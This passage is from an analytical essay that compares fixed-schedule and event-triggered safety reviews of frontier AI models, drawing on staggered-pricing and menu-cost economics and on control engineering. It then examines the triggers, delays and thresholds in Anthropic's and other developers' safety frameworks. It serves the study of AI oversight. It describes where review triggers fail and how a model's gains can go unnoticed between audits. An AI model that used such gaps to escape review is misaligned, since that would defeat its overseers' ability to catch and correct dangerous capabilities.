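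Simultaneous dates don't remove the inertia by themselves. If all four developers go by one another's existing safeguards in January, each sees three rivals at 0 and stops at 0.50. That is lower than the 0.64 they would reach by the end of a staggered round. A year later they would be at 0.75. If each instead trusts the others to go to the needed level, all four reach 1 at once. A regulator could bring this about by announcing a common target before the audits, though this would work with staggered dates too.

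Staggering price changes gives firms more information. *Imperfect Information and Staggered Price Setting* (Ball and Cecchetti, 1987) models firms that see their own sales change but can't tell whether demand has shifted across the economy or only for their own product. If firms take turns resetting prices, each can infer part of the answer from the prices others have just set, which it can't do when they all reset together. The drawback is the inertia that Taylor described. In the paper's calculations, staggering was better overall unless shocks to individual firms were small or firms cared a great deal about staying in line with one another's prices.

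An auditor who finds in April that a model can break into networks faces the same confusion, because the cause might be something this company did or an advance across the industry. A January report that another company's model had gained the same ability would suggest an industry-wide advance, and the auditor could warn the developers whose audits are due in July and October. Under Illinois's law, though, the public sees only part of each audit, and up to a month after the developer does. Ball and Cecchetti note that in their model, staggering would add no information if official figures came out sooner. Similarly, audit dates would matter less if developers and evaluators shared results quickly.

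A common jump is likely to be noticed much sooner if audits are staggered. When four annual audits are spaced a quarter apart, the first one after the jump comes within three months, and after six weeks on average. When all four happen at the same time, the average wait is six months.

Staggered dates also require fewer audit teams. If each audit takes one team three weeks, a single team can do four staggered audits in 12 weeks of work a year. Four simultaneous audits need four teams, each of which would have to find other work for the remaining 49 weeks. METR already can't measure every notable release, so finding three more qualified teams every January might be difficult.

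Simultaneous audits are better for comparing developers. If capability doubles every four months, models improve almost fivefold in the nine months between the January and October audits, and the auditors' tests probably improve as well. A ranking based on staggered audits would therefore partly reflect when each developer was audited. Evaluators could reduce this problem by also running each new test on an older model, though this would take extra work.

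Developers also have reasons to prefer a late date. Ball and Cecchetti quote the economist Arthur Okun, who argued that every employer would like to set wages after seeing what the others had done, but "everyone cannot exercise the preference to bat last". The last developer audited also puts off the cost of new safeguards for nine months longer than the first. In the basic version of Ball and Cecchetti's model, firms that choose their own dates never settle into a stable staggered pattern, even when staggering would be best for all of them. A regulator who wanted staggered audits would probably have to assign the dates, and could rotate them so that the same company didn't always go first.

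The laws mostly leave the staggering of reviews to chance. Illinois doesn't set a month for its yearly audits, but they may bunch up early in the year, because existing large developers all become subject to the requirement on the same January 1 and a company that newly passes the revenue test has until about the start of April. The EU code's six-monthly updates are timed from each model's last report, so they should spread out on their own.

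On balance, staggered audits with a stated level of safeguards look better than simultaneous ones, mainly because they give early warning. The warning is worth more if it brings the other audits forward. In the four-developer example, the three companies not audited first wait an average of 7.5 months after a jump common to all four. If the first auditor's finding made the other three audits due within a month, that average would fall to at most 2.5 months. This wouldn't help with a jump at only one company, because the first audit after the jump would usually be of another company's model.

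## Acting when the gap is large: state-dependent pricing and event-triggered review

Under a fixed schedule, the timing of a review doesn't depend on the size of a capability jump. In a **state-dependent model**, a firm changes a price once it has drifted far enough from the right level to justify the cost of the change. Event-triggered review works similarly if the trigger is a gap between what an AI system can do and what its safeguards can handle. Economists and control engineers have worked out how much better such a rule performs than a schedule, and when it performs no better. As with staggered contracts, applying their results to AI oversight is an analogy, and all the review figures are illustrative.

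### A fixed cost and a tolerated gap

Economists call the cost of changing a price a menu cost, after the expense of reprinting a restaurant's menu. The cost is fixed, so changing a price by 1% costs as much as changing it by 20%, and correcting a small pricing error isn't worth it.

The firm compares its price with the one that would bring the most profit today. While the gap between them is small, it leaves the price alone. When the gap reaches a limit, the firm pays the menu cost and moves the price back to about the right level, after which the gap starts to grow again.

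The best limit balances the cost of changing prices against the cost of having the wrong ones. Suppose the ideal price wanders at random with a variance of σ² a year. The firm loses *B* times the average squared gap each year, and each price change costs *c*. If it acts whenever the gap reaches *g* in either direction, it changes its price every *g*²/σ² years on average, and the average squared gap is *g*²/6. The yearly cost is

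*c*σ²/*g*² + *Bg*²/6,

which is lowest when *g*⁴ = 6*c*σ²/*B*.

The limit grows with the fourth root of the menu cost, so a menu cost 16 times as large only doubles the limit, and one ten-thousandth as large still leaves a limit a tenth as wide. A regulator following this rule would therefore tolerate a noticeable gap even if reviews were very cheap. *Small and Large Price Changes and the Propagation of Monetary Shocks* (Alvarez, Le Bihan and Lippi, 2014) finds the same fourth-root pattern in a more general model when menu costs are small.

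With a fixed limit on the gap, reviews automatically become more frequent when capability becomes more volatile. If volatility doubled, reviews would come four times as often. With calendar-based reviews, somebody would first have to notice the change and shorten the interval.

### Why the prices furthest out of line change first

In 1987 Andrew Caplin and Daniel Spulber published an example in which individual prices rarely change but the average price adjusts immediately. Suppose every firm lets its price fall up to 10% below its target before raising it, and firms' gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 10%. The money supply then rises by 1%. The tenth of firms nearest the limit raise their prices by about 10% each and the rest do nothing, so the average price rises by about 1%, in line with the money supply.

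This happens because the firms that change their prices are the ones whose prices are furthest out of line, which economists call the selection effect. Golosov and Lucas thought the example too unrealistic to compare with data, so they built a fuller model in *Menu Costs and Phillips Curves*. In their US data, inflation was about 2.5% a year, yet firms changed 22% of prices each month, and the average increase was 9.5%. Inflation alone would take almost four years to open a gap that large. They therefore added shocks to individual firms' productivity, which explain most of the price movement.

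They then simulated a sudden rise in the money supply. Firms whose prices were already too low made large increases, while some that had been about to cut their prices waited. Both responses pushed the average price up quickly. With Calvo's random dates, many of the firms that could change their price were already close to the right one, so the average moved much more slowly.

Selection would help an evaluator with little staff time in the same way. Suppose four developers' models have moved 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1 doublings beyond what their safeguards were built for, and the evaluator has time to review only one. Choosing at random would close a gap of 0.6 doublings on average. If reviews were triggered by a gap of one doubling, the evaluator would choose the fourth developer and close a gap of 1.1.

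### How long a small shock lingers

A simple formula measures how much selection matters. Alvarez, Le Bihan and Lippi (2016), in *The real effects of monetary shocks in sticky price models*, showed that the total effect of a small monetary shock on output depends on two features of price changes. Without the terms for the size of the shock and the supply of labor, their result gives a length of time:

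total lag = kurtosis / (6*N*),

where *N* is the number of price changes per firm per year. The total lag adds up the part of the shock that prices have not yet caught up with, over the whole period of adjustment. A lag of three months has the same total effect as leaving the entire shock unanswered for three months and then correcting it at once.

**Kurtosis** measures how much a set of changes mixes very small ones with very large ones. For changes that average zero, it is the average of their fourth powers divided by the square of their average squared value. If every change is 5% up or down, the kurtosis is 1. If half the changes are 1% and half are 9%, again up or down, it is about 2.

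Each rule produces a different distribution of price-change sizes. With a limit, every change is the same size, because the firm acts as soon as the gap reaches the limit. With Taylor's fixed intervals, the gap changes randomly for the same length of time before each price change, so the price changes follow a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. With Calvo's random dates, some firms act almost at once and others wait for years, which produces many small changes and a few very large ones.

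| Rule | Kurtosis | Total lag, two reviews a year | Total lag, one review a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the gap | 1 | 1 month | 2 months |
| Fixed intervals | 3 | 3 months | 6 months |
| Random dates | 6 | 6 months | 12 months |

The average lags for fixed intervals and random dates equal the average waits for an audit under those schedules. Triggering a review when the gap reaches a limit cuts the lag to a third of what fixed intervals give, without adding reviews. A regulator would need six evenly spaced reviews a year, or 12 at random times, to match two triggered ones.

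In a model where firms change prices either at random dates or when the gap reaches a limit, the kurtosis of price changes is 3 when 90% of changes happen at random dates and 10% happen because of the limit. By the formula, making one review in ten depend on the gap would halve the lag of a purely random system.

The effect weakens when one trigger covers too many things. Some models let a firm reprice all its products for a single menu cost, so it acts when the sum of their squared gaps gets large. If *n* products drift independently, the kurtosis of price changes is 3*n*/(*n* + 2), which is 1 for one product and 2.5 for ten. With more than about ten products, the firm changes its prices at nearly regular intervals, much as in Taylor's model. A review trigger based on the combined drift of many unrelated abilities could therefore end up close to a fixed schedule, while one that tracked only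 network hacking would keep its advantage.

Real firms fall between the extremes. In the first version of their paper, Alvarez and colleagues estimated a kurtosis of about 4 for US prices and 5 for French ones, after correcting for measurement errors and differences between products. In a plain-language summary, *Modelling sticky prices and the effect of monetary shocks* (2014), they concluded that Taylor's model would fit well if one had to choose a simple one.

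The formula has had one broad test. *Empirical Investigation of a Sufficient Statistic for Monetary Shocks* (Alvarez, Ferrara and colleagues, 2024) estimated how prices in about 120 French producer industries and 220 categories of consumer goods responded to monetary shocks. Both kurtosis and frequency were related to the response of producer prices as the theory predicts. Support was weaker for consumer prices, probably because the theory leaves out seasonal sales. Even where the formula worked, it explained only a small part of the differences between industries, so the lags in the table are better for ranking the rules than for forecasting.

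### The same ratio in control engineering

Engineers reached a matching result for machines. A digital controller, such as one that keeps a satellite pointing the right way, can correct errors at regular intervals or whenever an error reaches a limit. *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) compared the two methods for a quantity that wanders at random and returns to zero at each correction.

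With a variance of 1 per unit of time, the expected squared error grows from 0 to *h* over an interval of length *h*, so it averages *h*/2. With a limit of *d*, the average time between corrections is *d*² and the average squared error is *d*²/6. If both methods make equally many corrections, *d*² equals *h*, and the limit cuts the average squared error to a third. A periodic controller would have to act three times as often to match that. The average squared error was 4.7 times as large with a conventional controller, which applies a steady push between measurements instead of an instant correction.

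The same factor of three separates fixed intervals from a limit in the pricing models. For any rule that resets a randomly wandering gap to zero, the average squared gap is σ² × kurtosis/(6*N*). The rule that responds fastest to a small shock therefore also keeps the gap smallest in ordinary times.

A schedule makes some corrections too early and others too late. When it makes as many corrections as an event-triggered rule, the error is still within the limit on 68% of the scheduled dates, so a correction isn't yet worthwhile. On 5% of the dates, the error is more than twice the limit.

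Åström and Bernhardsson found a larger advantage for unstable systems, in which an error leads to further error. AI oversight might resemble these systems if a model's unreviewed abilities helped its developer build the next model faster. The advantage also remains if the controller checks for errors only at intervals, provided it checks much more often than it makes corrections.

Reviews can't follow one another as quickly as a machine's corrections can. *Event-Based Control over Networks* (Henningsson and Cervin, 2006) studies a controller that must wait a minimum time after each correction. If that minimum is three months for reviews, the paper's results imply that the best limit on the gap would make the average squared gap about 20% smaller than quarterly reviews would. Reviews would be nearly five months apart on average. A wider limit could match the quarterly schedule's average squared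 gap with 64% fewer reviews, averaging more than eight months apart. A regulator short of evaluators may prefer fewer reviews to a smaller gap.

Henningsson and Cervin also warn that if the quantity moves much more than the designers expected, it will usually have passed the limit by the time the controller may act again, so the rule becomes a fixed schedule at the minimum interval. They add that a rule based on a limit can be more sensitive to delay than a schedule. If a signal arrives late, the system can end up in a state where nothing triggers another one, whereas a schedule at least provides another chance to catch a missed problem at the next date.

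### Steady growth, with and without surprises

The threefold advantage comes from randomness. In 1977 Sheshinski and Weiss studied a seller whose ideal price rises at a steady, known rate. The gap between the actual and ideal price grows at the same rate after every change, so it reaches the limit at equal intervals. The seller could therefore schedule every change in advance without checking the gap.

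The same is true of perfectly steady progress in AI. If capability doubles every four months and Kestrel's safeguards can handle three doublings, a trigger set at three doublings leads to a review every 12 months. A yearly audit would work just as well, without any measurement between audits.

The two rules produce different results when capabilities jump ahead of the trend. Suppose 12 developers have safeguards like Kestrel's and yearly audits staggered a month apart. An unexpected advance adds one doubling, or four months of progress, to every model on the same day. With triggers, about a third of the developers are immediately past the limit and due for review, and the rest become due four months earlier than planned. With calendar reviews, the audit dates don't change, so the developers that were due within four months are past the limit until their audits, for about two months on average.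 The others are past it for four months, and the average over all 12 is about 3.3 months.

Even a modest jump matters here because a steady trend keeps bringing some developers close to the limit. When random movement matters more than the trend, few firms are near the limit at any moment, because those that reach it adjust their prices and move away from it. Alvarez and colleagues show in their comparison of state- and time-dependent models that a small shock then has almost no immediate effect. The immediate effect grows as the trend strengthens relative to the random movement. Predictable growth has accounted for at least half of recent AI progress, which favors event-triggered review when a surprise comes.

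### Small jumps and large jumps

The effect of a jump depends on its size relative to the tolerated gap. The table shows the chance that a jump makes a review due at once. In the random case, the gap moves randomly in both directions, and a small shock pushes a share of firms over the limit equal to half the square of the ratio in the left column. In the steady case, all movement before the jump came from a trend.

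| Jump, as a share of the tolerated gap | Limit, random movement | Limit, steady trend | Fixed dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 10% | 0% |
| 25% | 3% | 25% | 0% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 50% | 0% |
| 100% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 200% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The last column is zero in every row because a shock doesn't bring any scheduled review forward. When a limit on the gap triggers reviews and the gap moves randomly between them, doubling a small jump quadruples the number of immediate reviews. Once the jump is twice the tolerated gap, everyone acts immediately and no lag remains.

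A trigger responds quickly to a jump like Claude Mythos Preview's only if the tolerated gap is fairly small. The model gained about 8 points on Anthropic's index in two months, about 5 more than expected from the old trend. If safeguards had to last a year at the old rate, the tolerated gap would be 16 points, and the unexpected gain would be about a third of that. The chance of an immediate review would then be about 6% with random movement and 33% with a steady trend. If the safeguards had to last only a quarter, the tolerated gap would be 4 points, and the chances would be about 78% and 100%.

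Alvarez and colleagues prove that, for small shocks, the total lag is the same in both families of models if changes have the same frequency and kurtosis. A pure limit has a third of the kurtosis of fixed intervals, so it has a shorter lag at the same frequency. But a less selective system of triggers, with a kurtosis of 3, would respond to small shocks no faster than Taylor's contracts.

Auclert and colleagues extend the comparison from the total lag to the whole path of adjustment. They find that for shocks that cause inflation of up to about 5%, almost any plausible menu-cost model behaves like a Calvo model in which prices adjust faster. After larger shocks, prices in menu-cost models become more flexible than any such Calvo model predicts.

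Most of these results assume that gaps grow gradually. A new AI version can go far past the limit in a day, so a trigger can't cap the gap as it would for a slowly drifting price. But a trigger's advantage over a calendar can be greater than it is with gradual drift. Suppose a developer makes one dangerous jump a year on average, at random times, and nothing else changes. A yearly audit finds no jump 37% of the time, and the jumps it does find happened six months earlier on average. If the audit, decision and removal of access take 30 days, as in Kestrel's case, yearly audits lead to access being removed about 213 days after a jump on average. With a trigger that starts the audit within five days of the jump, removal takes at most 35 days.

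Rare, large jumps help the rest of the system less. Gertler and Leahy studied a case like this in *A Phillips Curve with an Ss Foundation* (2008). Auclert and colleagues explain that each firm in that model gets either no shock or one drawn from a wide range of sizes, so all firms are equally likely to change their prices in any period, whatever their previous gaps. The model then responds to small economy-wide shocks exactly as a Calvo model would, though faster than a Calvo model with equally frequent price changes. By analogy, large jumps at individual AI companies could prompt most of the reviews, and a small advance shared by the whole industry might go unreviewed for a long time.

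### What prices did after large shocks

The surge in energy costs in 2022 tested both families. Cavallo, Lippi and Miyahara (2023), in *Large Shocks Travel Fast*, collected food and drink prices from retailers' websites in six European countries and the United States. A typical product changed price 1.9 times a year before 2022 and an average of 4.3 times a year in 2022 and 2023. French manufacturing and services firms also began changing prices more than twice as often.

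A Calvo model can't reproduce this. In simulations, it first underestimated inflation and then overestimated it. The researchers' own model makes a price change more likely as the gap grows, and it matched the rise in frequency well. But its prices caught up with the shock faster than real ones did, which the researchers attribute to leaving out firms' reactions to one another's prices.

Most studies infer firms' gaps from their price changes. *Micro and macro cost-price dynamics in normal times and during inflation surges* (Gagliardone, Gertler and colleagues, 2025) measures them more directly, using quarterly records of Belgian manufacturers' prices and costs from 1999 to 2023. Firms with wider gaps were more likely to change their prices. But before the pandemic, the overall frequency of price changes was so stable that a Calvo model described inflation well. The same model explained only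 about two-thirds of the later inflation surge.

The evidence from exchange rates is weaker. Using monthly data from about 70 countries, Alvarez and colleagues found that, per percentage point, a 5.5% change in the exchange rate affected the next month's consumer prices nearly twice as much as a 1% change. The difference disappeared within two years, as it should if large shocks only speed up the adjustment. But when they excluded the largest devaluations, the result was no longer statistically significant.

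*State-Dependent or Time-Dependent Pricing*, Klenow and Kryvtsov's study of US consumer prices from 1988 to 2004, reports facts that neither family's early models could explain. The chance of a price change didn't depend on how long the price had lasted, which rules out Taylor's fixed contract lengths. The size of the change didn't depend on that time either, although in Calvo's model a longer wait should lead to a larger correction. When inflation rose, the average price change became larger but the share of prices changing stayed about the same, whereas in the first menu-cost models the share should have risen. Some later menu-cost models, which add shocks to individual firms, fit the facts better.

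These studies suggest that a schedule is a good approximation in calm periods and a poor one after a large shock. Calm years are therefore a bad test of an AI regulator's review calendar, because a yearly audit could seem adequate for several years and then fail at the first big jump in capability.

A surge in reviews can also cause delays because AI developers share a small pool of evaluators, whereas thousands of retailers can change their prices in the same week because each does its own work. If four developers' capabilities jumped at once and one team needed three weeks for each review, the last review would start nine weeks late. That is still much shorter than the 10.5 months the last developer waits on average with staggered yearly audits.

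### Who sees the gap, and who pays for it

A shop owner who charges the wrong price can see profits fall and bears the loss. A regulator usually can't see how far a model's capabilities have outpaced its safeguards, and other people bear the harm. Developers see more of this gap, but they don't bear all the harm either.

Under the formula for the best limit, a developer that bears only a sixteenth of the harm sets *B* at a sixteenth of its true value, so it prefers a limit twice as wide as the one that would be best for everyone. Reviews then come a quarter as often, and the average squared gap is four times as large. If the developer bears 1% of the harm, the limit is about three times as wide as it should be and reviews come a tenth as often. Laws that let developers choose their own triggers are therefore a concern, though the limit depends on the fourth root of *B* and so widens by a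 smaller factor than *B* shrinks.

Liability for harm would bring the developer's limit closer to the right one. The regulator could instead set the limit itself, but it would then need to know when a model had crossed it. Gagliardone and colleagues could measure firms' price gaps from outside only because they had detailed administrative records of quantities, sales and costs. AI regulators have no comparable data on models' abilities.

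The direction of the error also matters. Cavallo and colleagues note that a price 10% too low usually costs a firm more than one 10% too high, because the firm may sell many units at or below cost. Firms therefore raise prices more readily than they cut them. An AI developer's bias is the opposite of the one the public would want. Overly strict safeguards refuse harmless requests and annoy customers, so the developer has more reason to look for evidence that it can relax them than for evidence that they are too weak.

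### When finding out is the expensive part

In a menu-cost model, the firm always knows its gap and pays only to close it. In AI evaluation, measuring the gap often takes longer than closing it. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, while engineers could remove Kestrel's command-line access in two days. When the gap can be measured only with a slow test, nobody can tell whether it has crossed the limit until the test is done.

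Ricardo Caballero in 1989 and Ricardo Reis in 2006 analyzed pricing models in which firms pay to learn their current costs. In these models, if each observation costs the same, the best plan is to observe at equal intervals. This is again a fixed schedule, but the firm chooses it because information is expensive.

The best interval between tests depends on the cost of a test and how quickly the gap grows. If each test costs *c* and the gap wanders as before, the yearly cost of testing every *T* years is *c*/*T* + *B*σ²*T*/2, which is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/(*B*σ²)). A test at a quarter of the price should therefore be run twice as often. If the gap were visible for free and *c* were only the cost of correcting it, correcting it whenever it reached the best limit would cost 42% less in total than the best schedule, a saving that depends on the information being free.

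Sometimes a change can be noticed with almost no effort. A developer knows when it will release a new version or add a tool, without running any test. An incident can also reveal a problem that nobody was testing for. Similarly, in some of the pricing models, firms occasionally learn their costs by chance before the next planned observation. Triggers suit changes that are easy to notice, while a schedule makes more sense for abilities that only a long test can reveal.

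When both observing and changing a price are costly, the best rule combines a schedule with a limit. Alvarez, Lippi and Luigi Paciello studied this case in 2011. The firm observes its gap on a planned date, changes the price only if the gap is large enough, and then chooses the next date based on what it found.

For Kestrel, such a rule could begin with a short break-in test. Suppose the attack has ten steps. If the model completes three, the auditor might leave the safeguards alone and test again in six months. If it completes seven, the safeguards might still be adequate, but the auditor should test again within about a month. If it completes nine, the auditor would immediately begin a full three-week review. The EU code's quick tests work partly this way, but the code's six-month deadline for updated reports doesn't get shorter when a model comes close to a dangerous ability.

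## What can serve as a trigger, and how triggers fail

Event-triggered review is faster than scheduled review only if someone can detect a rise in capability before the next scheduled date, which is premise 4 of the argument for triggers. Whether this premise holds depends on what counts as an event, because some changes are obvious to anyone, while others show up only after weeks of testing.

### Training compute

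Before it starts training a model, a developer decides how much computing power to use, so compute can trigger a review months before there is anything to test. The owner of the data center may also know roughly how much the developer has used, but regulators mostly depend on the developer to report it.

A compute trigger misses improvements that take little compute, such as the better prompts and tools that Davidson and colleagues surveyed. Adding Kestrel's web browser, for example, required no training. Training methods also improve, so a new model can stay below a compute threshold and still have the same dangerous ability as an older model that exceeded it.

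### Benchmarks and dangerous-capability thresholds

Developers can run benchmarks on a model during training and can automate most of the work. Outsiders often depend on the developer for the results. In its pre-release assessment of how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

Using so many tests as triggers would produce false alarms. If each of 212 benchmarks independently had a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, each new model would have an 88% chance of setting off at least one. A stricter rule would cause fewer false alarms but miss more real gains. No rule of this kind detects an ability that nobody has written a test for.

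A dangerous-capability threshold describes what a model could help somebody do. One of Anthropic's, for example, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Such a threshold is closer to the harm than a benchmark score, but deciding whether a model has crossed it takes weeks of testing and a good deal of judgment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published policies of 12 AI companies. None scored above 25% for expressing its risk thresholds in numbers.

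### Releases, new tools and incidents

A public release is the easiest trigger to verify. The developer knows the date weeks ahead, so reviewers can start early, though they may have little time. METR had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1, half of what the EU code describes as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. A release trigger misses models that only employees use, such as the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

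The developer also decides when to give a model new tools or permissions, and software can log every such change. Using these changes as a trigger would have caught Kestrel's browser in March. This trigger misses tools that customers connect themselves and improvements in how a model uses the tools it already has. A company that adds a tool every week can't hold a three-week review each time, so it needs a way to identify the important additions.

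Incidents come later than other triggers, because the harm or near miss has already happened. The victim may notice before the developer does, as Hugging Face did. Some failures don't produce a visible incident. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers (filters that screen for misuse) that it hadn't noticed earlier, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A yearly audit that tested those filters on a random date would have had an 11 in 12 chance of falling within the gap.

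| Trigger | Who usually knows first | How early | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developer | Months before the model exists | Better methods, prompts and tools |
| Benchmark score | Developer | During training | Abilities without a test |
| Dangerous-capability threshold | Developer and invited experts | After weeks of testing | Abilities the testers failed to draw out |
| New release | Developer | Weeks before launch | Internal use and small updates |
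| New tools or permissions | Developer | Before the change | Tools that customers add |
| Incident | Victim or developer | After harm or a near miss | Abilities nobody has used yet |

Premise 4 is therefore true of developers much more often than of regulators.

### Anthropic's first triggers

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is the best-documented example of triggers in use, because the company has rewritten them several times and explained why. The first version, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to testing a model for dangerous abilities whenever its effective compute grew fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements made after training.

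**Effective compute** counts better training methods as well as more computing power. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines a tenfold increase as an improvement in performance equal to that from training the earlier model with ten times the compute.

The 2023 policy also called for a sixfold buffer, meaning that tests had to give a warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. If a model narrowly passed, its effective compute could then grow fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below that level.

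Testing at each fourfold increase in effective compute has the main advantage of a state-dependent rule, which is that tests come sooner when progress speeds up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year at the ordinary pace and 81-fold if progress doubles in speed. A fourfold increase takes about 7.6 months at the ordinary pace and 3.8 months at the faster one. If Anthropic tested only every six months, effective compute would grow threefold between tests at the ordinary pace and ninefold at the faster one, which would exceed the buffer.

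### Three days late, and no buffer

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the policy in its first year, and its page of policy updates lists the shortcomings (Anthropic, 2026). The most recent tests finished three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as having it reason step by step. In one area, the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because the company's methods couldn't predict it with confidence.

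The missing buffer matters much more than the three days, because without it nobody could be sure that a fourfold step was small enough. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, and said that numerical predictions might become necessary later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) listed, among the limitations of its analysis, the possibility that relevant capabilities would change suddenly with scale.

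The revised policy dropped the buffer requirement, kept the fourfold step and lengthened the interval from three months to six. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had forced teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly or improving their methods. This supports Gomez and colleagues' point about the burden of frequent audits.

Anthropic wanted to retest a model once enough improvements from fine-tuning and better prompting had built up, but it had no way to measure them, so it used the six-month interval in place of a trigger. In the pricing models, too, a schedule is the better choice when observing the gap is expensive.

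Testing also takes time. Under version 2.2, Anthropic aimed to finish the tests and reach a decision within about a month of the trigger. At the faster pace in its example, a model would by then be about 5.8 times past its last full assessment, which the old sixfold buffer would only just have covered.

### A threshold that became hard to rule out

The policy's most troublesome trigger concerns AI that can automate AI research, which could bring on every other danger sooner. In 2025 Anthropic set one threshold as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It also set an easier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If a model was below the checkpoint, Anthropic could rule out that it had reached the threshold without testing for it.

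METR's time-horizon estimates rose from near the bottom of that range to well above the top in the six months between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

After that, Anthropic had to judge directly whether a model had crossed the threshold. On February 10, 2026, it decided that Opus 4.6 hadn't, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. In its risk report that month, the company argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on some non-public material, found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion.

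Anthropic had also adopted a simpler trigger. When it released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on the risk of AI sabotage for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Telling whether one model is better than another is much easier than deciding whether a model could replace a junior researcher. Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 report under this promise while the harder question was still in dispute.

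Version 3.0 followed two weeks later with a single research threshold, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic clarified the definition in April and revised it in July, conceding that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under version 3.4, a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress has doubled or is expected to double, provided that automation is plausibly a major cause and further acceleration seems likely.

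No later version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

### Four months to declare a crossing

Under the new definition, Anthropic still took months to decide that it had met the threshold. In the public version of its August report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. The company was less sure in the private version, according to Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated from figures in that version that one of the company's main indicators implied a 1.97-fold speedup.

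METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

On November 2, in a filing for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that it might soon meet the threshold. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company also admitted it had noticed an earlier acceleration only after it happened. Anthropic declared the threshold met on November 10, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) points out that a document dated November 9 had stated, with some uncertainty, that Anthropic's newest model did not meet the threshold.

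If the July models had already crossed the threshold, Anthropic declared it at least 118 days late. With six-monthly reviews, the average wait would have been 91 days, but a schedule wouldn't necessarily have led to an earlier declaration. The August report was a periodic review, and a month after July 15 it concluded that the threshold had not been crossed. The delay came from the difficulty of judging whether the models had crossed it, and that difficulty remains whether a date or an event prompts the review.

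Expecting a doubling in the pace of progress, instead of waiting to observe one, helps with this kind of delay. A company can measure its pace only after several models have come out, and by then the acceleration is well under way. A forecast can come earlier, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

### When the company's own decision starts the clock

Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already publicly analyzed. It must also produce an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The 30 days start at the determination, so a company that took 118 days to recognize the risk could take 148 days in total to produce the analysis.

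The regular reports are a weaker backstop for internal models than they seem, because they usually depend on the same judgment as the 30-day rule. Apart from models used for large-scale, fully autonomous research, a report has to include an internal model only if Anthropic has already determined that it could pose significantly greater risks. If the company wrongly concludes that a model is no more dangerous than its predecessors, both the 30-day rule and the next scheduled report can miss the model.

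A policy can also give a developer a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund discuss this problem in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under Anthropic's old policy, a crossing could oblige the company to add very expensive safeguards or even pause development. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause. This worried Williams and Freund at first, but they came to think that honesty about the company's constraints was better than a promise it wouldn't keep.

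The November declaration fits their argument, since Anthropic declared a crossing once the consequences were milder. But a trigger with mild consequences may not reduce the risk much. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Under version 3.4, crossing the research threshold doesn't automatically require such a pause.

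### What other companies promise

Stelling and colleagues also scored how clearly each company's 2025 policy commits to regular testing. Anthropic, the only company to specify both a time interval and an amount of compute growth, got 100%. The Korean company Naver got 90% for promising to test every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Microsoft got 75% for promising to retest at least every six months. Google DeepMind got 10% and OpenAI got 0%.

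The triggers in OpenAI's April 2025 framework are events. They include a new frontier model that the company plans to release, an internal AI agent that substantially advances the frontier, and a significant change in how the company offers an existing model. The framework has no fixed interval for retesting a model that hasn't changed.

In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. Its 2025 framework instead uses "alert thresholds", test results that indicate a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. These can give early warning, but only if the next round isn't too far away.

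The scores measure written promises, and companies may test more often than they promise to. OpenAI, for instance, has published safety test results with its major releases for years. Companies also change their promises. Anthropic replaced its policy two months after Stelling and colleagues published their scores, and version 3.4 has no fourfold step. Anthropic now decides what counts as "significantly more capable" without a numerical threshold.

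### Should testing wait for a jump?

Stelling and colleagues object to tying the frequency of tests to noticing a jump in capability. By the time anyone notices, the model may already be more capable than its safeguards can handle. The rule is also somewhat circular, because the company may need to run the tests to detect the jump that is supposed to trigger them.

One reply is to leave a safety margin, which Stelling and colleagues also recommend. The margin has to cover growth until the next quick test plus growth while the company responds. If quick tests are *h* months apart, the response takes *r* months, capability doubles every *D* months and progress runs at *k* times the expected pace, the required margin is

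*M* = 2^(*k*(*h* + *r*)/*D*).

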